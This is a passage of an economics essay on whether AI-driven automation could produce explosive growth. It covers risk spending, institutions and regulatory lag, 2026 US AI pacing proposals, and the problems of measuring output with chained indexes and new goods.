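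Jones's calculations leave out the possibility of reducing the risk before going ahead. Jones (2025) considers this possibility in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

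Spending of this size would not slow growth much. If an economy growing by 30% a year cut investment from 20% to 15% of output to pay for it, growth would still be 22.5%. If people cut consumption instead, growth need not slow at all. Only a decision to delay or stop using the technology would prevent explosive growth.

### A few patient investors

Growth can continue even if not everyone wants it. Suppose that people who own 99% of the capital spend all their income, while the owners of the other 1% reinvest everything at a return of 30%. Total growth is only 0.3% a year at first. But those who reinvest have as much capital as everyone else combined after 15 years, and 90% of the total after 23. If they start with a millionth of the capital, they catch up in 46 years.

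Automation may move money towards people who save. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than people who live on wages. In other models they review, the effect is the opposite, because most of the capital belongs to retired people who want to spend their money soon. Governments can also keep investment high. China has invested more than 40% of its output for most of the past two decades, and a state that fears a rival may care more about keeping up than about consumption.

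This is a strong objection to the idea that satiation will end growth, but it assumes that the patient owners can earn 30% however large their share becomes. If they need workers, materials or customers from the rest of the economy, their returns will fall as they outgrow it. A low rate of reinvestment also delays a singularity. In Roodman's equation, permanently cutting all investment by 90% would put the singularity about 250 years away instead of 25. A growing group of reinvestors would shorten that delay.

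The objection is stronger when growth is dangerous. Jones's model has a single planner who decides for everyone. In reality, a company or state that keeps using a risky AI gets much of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of extinction. If most people have a θ of 2 and want to stop after 4.5 years, a few with a θ of 1 may still want to continue for 40 years. The cautious majority would then need laws, and the power to enforce them, to stop the others.

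## Property, regulation and political conflict

Someone who reinvests a fortune at 30% a year needs courts to recognise her factories as hers, customers to pay what they promised, and the government not to close the factories before they have earned back their cost. Economists call the rules that secure these conditions, and the organisations that enforce them, institutions.

Most growth equations have no term for institutions, but they depend on assumptions about them. Modellers who have a fixed share of output go into new capital assume that owners expect to keep what they build. If they use one production function for both steel mills and car factories, they assume that enforceable contracts get the steel from one to the other and that markets move workers and machines to where they produce most. If they keep the same parameter values for 25 years, they also assume that nobody changes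 the rules in that time.

### Institutions as a constant

When economists do include institutions in a growth model, they usually treat them as a constant. In the Cobb–Douglas function Y = A K^α L^(1−α), that constant is part of A. Economists calculate A as a residual, the output that measured capital and labour cannot explain. As the Foundation for American Innovation's article points out, the residual therefore mixes new technology with better institutions and anything else that affects efficiency.

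Institutions can also affect investment. Suppose that thieves or officials take a share p of all capital every year and spend it. Investors then earn r − p instead of r, and the Ramsey rule gives growth of

g = (r − p − ρ)/θ

With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, an economy whose capital returns 5% a year grows by 4% a year if property is safe, and not at all if p is 4%. At the same p, an economy whose capital returns 31% would still grow by 26%, down from 30%. A level of theft that stops growth in an ordinary economy would therefore slow explosive growth only a little, unless the prospect of so much wealth tempted people to take more of it.

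In Roodman's equation, ẏ = sy^(1+B), a constant of this kind is part of s. Bad institutions would therefore delay the singularity, as low investment does, but not prevent it. To keep the growth rate steady with B at 0.55, institutions would have to reduce s by about 32% every time output doubled.

### The evidence that institutions matter

Rich countries tend to have secure property rights, but this may be only because they can afford good courts. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for their work on institutions, tried to separate cause from effect in 2001. They looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and affected today's incomes only through them. They chose the death rates of early European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. Where many Europeans died, few settled, and the colonial powers set up systems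 for extracting wealth. Where Europeans survived, they settled and demanded the protections they had at home. The three economists argued that both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule.

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" used death rates among European settlers to predict how well 64 former colonies protected investors from expropriation in 1985–95, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then used the predictions to explain incomes in 1995. Each extra point multiplied income per person by about 2.6, so the gap of just over two points between Nigeria and Chile implied a seven- or eightfold difference.

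Edward Glaeser and colleagues objected in 2004 that settlers also brought education and skills, which could explain the same pattern. They added that some poor countries had grown rich under dictators with good economic policies and had improved their institutions afterwards. David Albouy challenged the data in 2012. He found that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries, and that the data mixed rates for soldiers on campaign with rates for soldiers in barracks. When he corrected for these problems, the link became too weak to rely on. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that their result held if they limited the influence of the highest and least reliable death rates.

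Korea is easier to interpret because its two halves shared a language, a culture and a history until 1945. By 2000, income per person was about $16,000 in the South and $1,000 in the North, according to a 2005 survey by Acemoglu and colleagues. Migrants from poor countries to the United States also immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's article. They have the same skills they had at home, so the rise must come from the rest of the economy, though that includes American machines and technology as well as institutions.

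If the two Koreas started level in 1945, a sixteenfold gap by 2000 means their growth differed by about 5 percentage points a year. So bad institutions can prevent growth that good ones allow. But no country has sustained growth of 30% a year, so this evidence doesn't show whether today's best institutions would allow it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that theories based on institutions should make us less confident that multiplying workers is enough for explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, acknowledges that its main argument leaves institutions out.

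### Laws take years

Treating institutions as constant is reasonable at ordinary growth rates, because legislators can adjust the rules before the economy has changed much. The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, is a typical major law. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and companies had to comply from May 2018, six years and four months later.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth of the economy in six years and four months |
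|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 81 times |

At 100% growth, the law would take effect in an economy 81 times as large as the one its authors had in mind.

Such delays can make it impossible to steer growth at all. Suppose a government wants growth to slow smoothly to zero as output approaches a chosen size M, but its rules always reflect the economy of D years ago:

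ẏ = ry(1 − y(t − D)/M)

Ecologists use this equation for animal populations whose food supply responds late. The outcome depends on r times D, where r is the continuously compounded growth rate of a small economy. If rD is below 0.37, output settles smoothly at M. If it is between 0.37 and 1.57, output overshoots M and then returns to it. Above 1.57, output keeps swinging above and below M. With the GDPR's delay, rD is 0.19 for 3% growth, 1.66 for 30% and 4.4 for 100%. With laws this slow, a government could therefore easily control 3% growth but not 30% growth.

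Governments can reduce the problem by writing rules that tighten automatically, or by acting faster. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared the Covid-19 pandemic. But handing out money or forbidding something is quicker than writing detailed rules and training inspectors to enforce them.

### How regulation slowed nuclear power

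Nuclear power is the clearest modern case of a fast-growing technology that stalled partly because of regulation. According to the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, nuclear plants produced about 80 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1970, 710 in 1980, 2,000 in 1990 and 2,600 in 2000. Output therefore grew 24% a year in the 1970s, 11% in the 1980s and under 3% in the 1990s. It was only slightly higher in 2020 than in 2000.

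In the United States, regulators tightened safety rules during the 1970s and again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, often while reactors were under construction. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. The cheapest reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt, while most reactors still unfinished in 1979 cost several thousand dollars per kilowatt.

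Regulation was only one cause of the slowdown in nuclear construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crises of the 1970s, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build. France still raised the nuclear share of its electricity from under 10% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990, because the government wanted reactors and ordered them in standard designs. Elsewhere, many governments and utilities made similar decisions to slow down separately, without a treaty. They lost little economic growth because coal and gas could produce the same electricity, but a country that gave up machine workers would have no such substitute.

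### Licences, liability and reserved jobs

A licence adds a step to the feedback loop. If AI researchers could not use a new system until it had passed a 30-day review, each generation would take at least 30 days. By Ord's theorem, this minimum would rule out infinite growth on a fixed date. The review would hardly matter to a laboratory that produces a new system every six months, but it would more than halve the pace of one that could otherwise produce a system every three weeks. A review that applied only to public release would not have these effects, because AI could keep improving itself inside the company.

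Liability makes developers pay for the damage their systems do, so they will deploy those systems more carefully. In the equation with a damping term, liability slows growth more and more only if damage rises faster than output. If damage stays at 2% of output, liability acts like a tax.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider laws that reserve certain work for people, for example in courts and hospitals. Such laws would create slow tasks, which limit output when the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1. If people had to perform a quarter of all tasks and σ were 0.5, automating the rest could raise output at most 16-fold, even if workers moved to the reserved jobs. That is still growth of 32% a year if spread over ten years, but under 10% if spread over 30. Such laws could prevent explosive growth only if they covered far more than courts and hospitals.

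### Organisations that change slowly

Old rules and habits can also slow growth without any new law, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Before a new AI capability affects the economy, companies have to build it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI does little to speed up the later steps. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. In his World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

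The history of steam power supports this view. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article published by the IMF (2025), found that the gains from steam in Britain came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, steam-powered industries were a small part of the economy, and workers had to move into factories before the rest of it could benefit.

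The newsletter adds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, while regulation keeps the real bottlenecks in place. In law, faster work may just let both sides prepare more arguments, with no gain for society.

But new firms do not have to reorganise. The railway companies in Schumpeter's example did not need stagecoach owners to change, and a firm that starts with machine workers has no old routines to replace. Slow reorganisation therefore limits growth more in fields that the state runs or licenses, such as hospitals and airports, than among firms that make chips and robots for one another. Even those firms would need land, electricity and building permits. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which they thought in September 2025 was nowhere near happening.

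### Expropriation and war

Explosive growth could itself make property less secure. If machines do most of the work, most income goes to their owners, and everyone else has a strong reason to vote for a larger share or to seize one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes a wealth tax, a universal basic income and treating AI as a commons. A wealth tax of 2% a year would lower growth from 30% to 28%, by the formula with p. But owners who expected to lose everything within a year or two would stop investing even at very high returns, or would spend their money on guards and lobbyists.

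The same paper also proposes caps on resource use, because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing more. A strict cap on energy use would slow growth much more than a wealth tax would. Output could then grow only as fast as energy use per dollar of output fell, and in recent decades it has fallen by 1% to 2% a year.

War can do more damage in a shorter time. Japan's output roughly halved in 1945, though it passed its wartime peak within about ten years. An economy that loses half its output and then resumes its old growth rate loses one doubling, which takes 23 years to regain at 3% growth but less than three at 30%. In Roodman's equation, halving output would also lower the growth rate, so the singularity would be about 37 years away instead of 25. A war would therefore prevent explosive growth only if it destroyed nearly everything or wiped out the knowledge and institutions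 needed to rebuild.

### Politics that speeds growth up

War can also speed up growth. American output grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, as the government ordered huge numbers of weapons and paid for new factories. Growth this fast could not have lasted, because it drew on the many workers and machines left idle since the Depression. An economy with machine workers could build more of them, which would remove one of the limits that ended the wartime growth.

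States compete even in peacetime. If two countries start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the faster one is about ten times as large after ten years. Few governments would willingly fall that far behind, and the fear of doing so pushes them to allow growth that their voters might prefer to slow down.

Deregulation is the usual response. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a planned rule on AI exports because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to the online law journal Just Security. The administration's AI Action Plan promised less red tape and a "try-first" culture, according to another Just Security article. Removing a bad rule usually raises output once, rather than permanently raising the growth rate. It could do more if the rule had been slowing a feedback loop, for example by adding two years to the construction of every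 power station.

### Could regulation stop explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation as one of the most serious arguments against explosive growth. Developers train advanced AI in huge data centres, which inspectors can find, and a visible accident could frighten governments into restricting it. Erdil and Besiroglu still judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, because the restrictions would have to last for decades across a large part of the world while the economic and military rewards for breaking them kept growing.

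Restrictions on the spread of productive technology have a poor record. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But England was trying to keep a technology for itself, which is different from persuading every country to do without it.

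Erdil and Besiroglu think a better guide is nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. That may understate its success, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and only nine have them today. But Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, stress that this took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that open models anyone can download are only months behind the best.

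Limits on training also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $6,000 and $350,000 in ten years. Strict limits would probably slow these trends, because researchers discover better methods partly by training large models. But if the cost did fall to a few thousand dollars, no government could monitor everyone who could afford it.

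A smuggler can carry an AI model on a disk, but an explosively growing economy would be much harder to hide. Running a billion digital workers would take about eight million servers at Binder's estimate of 130 workers per server. The servers would draw roughly 90 gigawatts, the output of 90 large nuclear reactors. Most of the best chips come from a few factories, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines they need. If governments agreed to limit chips and power stations, they could detect large violations even after everyone had the software. The greater danger to such an agreement is a powerful state that breaks it openly.

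### What governments did in 2026

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an order inviting AI developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Ten days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company responded by cutting off all its customers, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

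The government lifted the ban at the start of July. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the episode had turned voluntary review into required oversight. In early August the administration reportedly completed its review framework but refused to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

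A government that had promised not to license AI withdrew two leading models with a single letter. Sending a letter is far quicker than passing a law, and quick enough to matter even in an economy that doubles every year. But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and an economy growing by 30% a year expands by only 1.4% in that time. The ban also restricted who could use the models, but not how fast Anthropic could develop new ones.

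Later proposals would limit the pace of development. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier" of automated AI research. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. Three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the act as a minimum standard that states could exceed, with emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

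*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act with two rival bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release advanced models, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used internally, which a review covering only public release would miss.

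If AI capability could grow by no more than a fixed percentage a year, no singularity could occur, but somebody would have to measure capability and choose the percentage. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing AI would involve, though he expects governments to attempt it soon.

None of the three bills is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although its emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If the effective supply of computing power for AI keeps growing tenfold a year, it will grow about 30-fold in those 18 months.

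### Holding a limit worldwide

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves out open models, including the leading Chinese ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American limit would still slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal. If China took the lead, however, the limit would slow only the United States.

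A lasting limit therefore needs an agreement. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an agreement that would include a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development. Amodei also sets out principles for domestic laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such rules would restrict both Anthropic and its competitors.

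An agreement between the United States and China could probably slow AI development for several years, because these two countries have nearly all the leading developers and advanced chips are still scarce. Sustaining it for several decades would be much harder, because more countries would become able to build advanced AI, each new government could withdraw, and the gain from withdrawing first would grow as the technology improved. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore probably right that regulation will not permanently block explosive growth if machines can do nearly all work. But even a ten-year delay would give legislators time to pass a law that took as long as the GDPR did, before the economy had been transformed.

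## What output means when the economy changes beyond recognition

Capping growth at some percentage a year, or forecasting that it will reach 30%, requires a single number for output. Statisticians have to construct that number for gross world product (GWP), because tonnes of steel and haircuts have no common physical unit. Their choice of method makes little difference while the quantities of most goods change by a few percent a year, but a large difference when some goods become a thousand times as plentiful and others are entirely new.

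### Growth as a weighted average

Statisticians start with what people spend and remove changes in prices. If people spend $100 on bread one year and $121 the next, and a loaf costs 10% more, they have bought 10% more bread. To combine bread with everything else, statisticians average the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its share of total spending:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to output. A Divisia index updates the weights w at every moment. Statistical offices instead update them every quarter or year and multiply each period's growth factors together, which they call chaining.

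Spending shares are sensible weights because prices reflect what buyers would pay for one more unit. But the formula yields only growth rates. To express output as an amount, such as the $73,640 billion that Roodman uses for 2019, statisticians also have to choose a base year for prices, here 1990. The y in Roodman's equation therefore depends on prices, unlike the energy in sunlight, which a physicist can measure without them.

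### One history, three growth rates

Suppose an economy produces only computing and haircuts, and people spend half their money on each. Over 30 years, the quantity of computing rises a thousandfold, or 26% a year, while the number of haircuts stays the same. Computing becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to 1%.

Suppose an economy starts with one haircut and one unit of computing, each priced at $1, and ends with one haircut, still priced at $1, and 1,000 units of computing. If computing then makes up 1% of spending, all 1,000 units together cost about one cent. Output has risen from $2 to $1,001 at the old prices, but only from just over $1.00 to $1.01 at the new prices.

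A chained index also depends on when computing's share fell. The table assumes this share fell steadily as computing became more plentiful, as it would in the CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6.

| Weights | Total growth of output | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 500-fold | 23% |
| Chained | 2.8-fold | 3.5% |
| New prices | 1% | 0.03% |

Valuing output at the old prices counts the thousandth unit of computing as much as the first, when computing was scarce, while valuing it at the new prices counts even the first unit as almost nothing. Chaining is usually the best of the three methods because it values each additional unit at roughly what people paid for it at the time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis switched to chaining in 1996, partly because using a single year's prices had exaggerated the contribution of computers to growth.

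Even the chained figure depends on when computing's share fell. Chained output would have grown by only 7% if the share had dropped to 1% at the start, and 32-fold if it had stayed at 50% until the last moment.

### The same goods in a different order

Chained growth can also depend on which good grows first. Take an economy that starts with one unit of food and one concert. As people get more food, they spend a smaller share of their money on it. That share is 1/(1 + f), where f is the amount of food, and they spend the rest on concerts. Eventually both goods become ten times as plentiful.

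If food grows first, the index rises 1.8-fold while the share of spending on food falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Concerts then grow tenfold while taking up 10/11 of spending, which multiplies the index by 8.1, for a total of 14.7. If concerts grow first, they take up only half of spending, so they multiply the index by 3.2. Food then multiplies it by 1.8 again, for a total of 5.7, even though the economy ends up with the same goods as when food grows first.

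Now suppose that food grows, then concerts grow, then food shrinks back to one unit, and finally concerts shrink back too. The economy is back where it began, but the index is 2.6 times as high. *Divisia price and quantity indices* (Balk, 2005) analyses this property by treating the index as a line integral, a sum along a route. Like the distance on a car's odometer, it depends on the route as well as on the start and end points.

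*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) explains that the problem disappears if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Growth in the index then always makes people better off, and the order of events does not matter. Most growth models assume such preferences, but the assumption is plainly false, since a billionaire spends a far smaller share on food than someone who is starving.

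The error from chaining seems to be small in ordinary times. Ehemann's *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative Indexes* defines chain drift as the gap between growth from a chained index and growth from comparing only the first and last periods. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found little of it in consumer prices between 1999 and 2017, according to *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021). But no change in that period came close to a thousandfold change across half the economy.

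In *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf find that measured growth in the postwar United States differs considerably depending on whether GDP is calculated with a standard index or in units of consumption goods.

### New goods and the price of light

A good that did not exist last year has no growth rate, because its quantity rises from zero. Bresnahan and Gordon's *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996) noted that the US consumer price index often added new products many years after they went on sale, so it missed their early improvements and price cuts. The index also left out the value people gained from having the product at all.

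Bresnahan and Gordon use Sears catalogues to illustrate how hard it is to compare living costs when the available goods change. According to official price indexes, people needed more than ten times as much money in 1993 as in 1893 to live equally well. But someone choosing between the two catalogues might prefer 1893 prices for steak and work trousers, and 1993 prices for video recorders and disc players. They guess that most people would say the cost of living rose by a factor of three, five or seven.

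If the true figure is five rather than ten, official statistics left out a doubling of real income over the century, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. An error of this size is too small to explain the gap between the 7.1% growth that Roodman's equation implied for 2019 and the 2.9% that was measured.

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) studied light, a need people have met with very different goods. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each. Gathering and chopping wood for 60 hours would have produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours of work paid for 52 years of light from such a bulb, so the price of light, measured in hours of work, had fallen by a factor of about 500,000.

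Conventional price indexes tracked the prices of goods people bought to make light, such as candles and bulbs, rather than the price of light itself. According to The Economist's *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), the price in these indexes rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, while the price of a given amount of light fell more than a hundredfold. Nordhaus estimates that the indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

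Correcting this error hardly changes total output, because light has a small weight. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) reports an estimate that the world has spent about 0.72% of its output on light for 300 years. At that weight, even the 500,000-fold fall in price adds only about 10% to measured output.

People surely gained more than 10% from being able to read, work and meet after dark. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that the value of a good also depends on what people have built around it. A car was worth less before there were good roads and petrol stations, and it is worth more today partly because people have built suburbs where they can hardly live without one. Judging the car by the needs of only one period is like using only old or only new weights.

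### When better technology lowers measured growth

New goods can reduce growth even if statisticians measure everything perfectly. For example, an economy might produce only food, in a quantity that grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so they gradually shift their spending to music. As in Baumol's cost disease, growth falls from 5% towards 1%. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the same example.

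After someone invents the musical quartet, people have as much food as they would have had without it, and they have music as well. Yet measured output eventually falls below that of the economy without music, by a factor that grows without limit. If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls again, even though people then have exactly what they would have had if nobody had invented them.

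Trammell takes this further in a model where every good has a singularity but GDP has none. Goods become free one after another, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already have. A worker can produce 1/(t* − t) of each good, where t* is the date on which that good becomes free. As that date approaches, people have nearly all they want of the good and spend more on goods that are still scarce. Its share of spending falls exactly as fast as its growth rate rises, so its contribution to GDP growth stays the same.

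If one unit of time in the model is 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year forever. The quantity of a good that will become free in a century grows by 1.4% a year. The quantity of a good that will become free in two years grows by 11% a year, but people spend less than a seventh as much on it as on the first good.

The exact balance depends on the functions Trammell chose, and other choices could make growth rise or fall. He tentatively suggests that a similar process helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been nearly constant since families became smaller. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2024) reaches a related result in a model where the same number of new goods appears each year. If prices and quantities follow a suitable path after each good appears, measured GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. Limits on energy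 and matter therefore do not directly limit an index, although they limit the goods it measures.

So machines that could do every job might transform life without explosive growth in GWP. They could make existing goods very quickly while also inventing many new ones that are slower to produce. People could also come to spend most of their income on things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or historical artefacts. Trammell estimates about a one-in-three chance that a permanent bottleneck of this kind will arise before growth has risen more than tenfold. He notes that a ban on renting out beaches would remove them from GDP and could let measured growth explode, even though it would make people worse off.

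Trammell thinks measured growth is about equally likely to peak above or below ten times today's rate. If machines automate everything, the middle half of his estimates for the peak runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it shows how little we can learn from past data about what people will spend their money on when almost everything they now buy is cheap.

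### When growth brings little benefit

Measured output can also overstate how much people gain. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, an index with fixed price weights would soar. At $2 a litre, the juice would be worth more than 20 million times current GWP, although most people would gain little from it. Chaining would largely avoid this error, because the price of juice would collapse.

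Changes in taste are harder to handle. Bresnahan and Gordon imagine that people start buying skirts with low hemlines and statisticians count these as a valuable new good. When high hemlines come back a few years later, statisticians would have to count those as new too. Measured output would rise each time, even though people only wanted a change.

GWP also includes investment. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates, people consume nothing, so nobody would benefit from the growth until the owners used some of the new capacity for consumption.

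Economists often estimate the benefits of growth by assuming a fixed relationship between consumption and satisfaction. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists might observe that people with many horses gain little from another, and conclude that further growth would be almost worthless. They would be wrong if growth brought new products, such as medicine or music.

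Trammell and Jones try to include such gains by using the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. This value equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the satisfaction they get from an extra dollar. The Ramsey rule, in turn, connects changes in the value of a dollar to interest rates. Together, these give

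growth of lifetime satisfaction = growth of the value of life + ρ − i

where ρ is impatience and i is the interest rate. For the United States between 1940 and 2024, one set of data gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. At that rate, lifetime satisfaction has risen about sevenfold since 1940, while the usual method gives roughly a doubling.

New and better goods could explain the difference, because they raise the limit on how much satisfaction people can get. But an error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the answer by one point a year. Trammell and Jones calculate that if the correct interest rate is four points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime satisfaction has fallen by more than half since 1940. That is hard to believe, so although the method is evidence that GDP omits a great deal, it is weaker evidence of how much.

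### Infinities that come from the measure

Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks, and engineers reduce the failure rate by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is a hyperbola with a singularity in year 10, even though all that happens that year is that the machine stops making mistakes. Ord uses a similar example, the mean time between failures, to distinguish two kinds of singularity. A coordinate singularity comes from the way people measure something, while an essential singularity remains under any change of measure. The terms come from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish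 that it came only from the coordinates.

The derivation of hyperbolic growth replaced output y with x = y^(−B), which falls steadily to zero. In the machine example, x is the failure rate, which can be zero, but for GWP, x can reach zero only if output is infinite.

Changing the scale does not always remove an infinity. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but if a quantity becomes infinite on a fixed date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Output and its logarithm are similar in this sense, but tasks per failure and the percentage of correct answers are not.

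The research organisation METR publishes a widely used measure of AI called the time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind tested. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems. Ord also doubts that longer time horizons would drive an intelligence explosion, because longer times between failures do not by themselves shorten the time needed to build the next system.

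GWP can have the same problem. If computing in the example with haircuts became free and unlimited, output measured at the old prices would be infinite. Chained output would be only 2.83 times its starting level, barely more than after the thousandfold increase. But if energy use rises in proportion to output, infinite output would require infinite energy, so no choice of index can avoid the physical limits.

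### Whose consumption counts

National accounts treat a worker's lunch as final consumption, which is part of GDP. They treat the electricity a company's server uses as a cost of production, like a bakery's flour, and do not count it separately. A digital worker would therefore add to GWP through what it produced for others, but its upkeep would count as a cost.

Roodman suggests that if AI is doing the accounting a century from now, gross world product (GWP) may come to include the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber people. He acknowledges that this may sound absurd. Even a simpler change, such as counting the electricity used by digital workers as their consumption, would raise GWP without any change in production.

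The number of people already makes a large difference when economists measure welfare instead of output. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) counts each additional life as a benefit in itself. Across countries since 1960, a 1% increase in population has added about as much to total welfare, on average, as an increase of nearly 3% in consumption per person.

If artificial minds counted toward welfare as people do and far outnumbered them, each doubling of their number would be worth roughly as much as an eightfold rise in consumption per mind. Their owners could double the number by buying more servers and copying software. Measured welfare could then grow explosively while human living standards stayed the same. That growth would be real only if the copies had experiences, which we cannot determine from prices or quantities.

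## What data and fuller models say about how far growth could go

The world economy has grown much more slowly in recent decades than Roodman's equation implies, and errors in measuring output are too small to explain the gap. Some factor missing from the equation may already be slowing growth, long before output approaches infinity.

### The growth that did not happen

Apart from a depreciation term too small to matter here, the growth rate in the equation is sy^B, where y is gross world product (GWP) in billions of dollars. Roodman estimates s at 0.000147 and B at 0.552. GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion, so the equation gives a growth rate of 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 0.071, or 7.1% a year. GWP actually grew by 2.9%. Roodman's three other versions, which use different selections of the data, give between 4.4% and 8.5%.

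The gap opened gradually. The table compares the growth rate the equation implies at the start of each decade with average growth over that decade.

| Period | Growth implied by the equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

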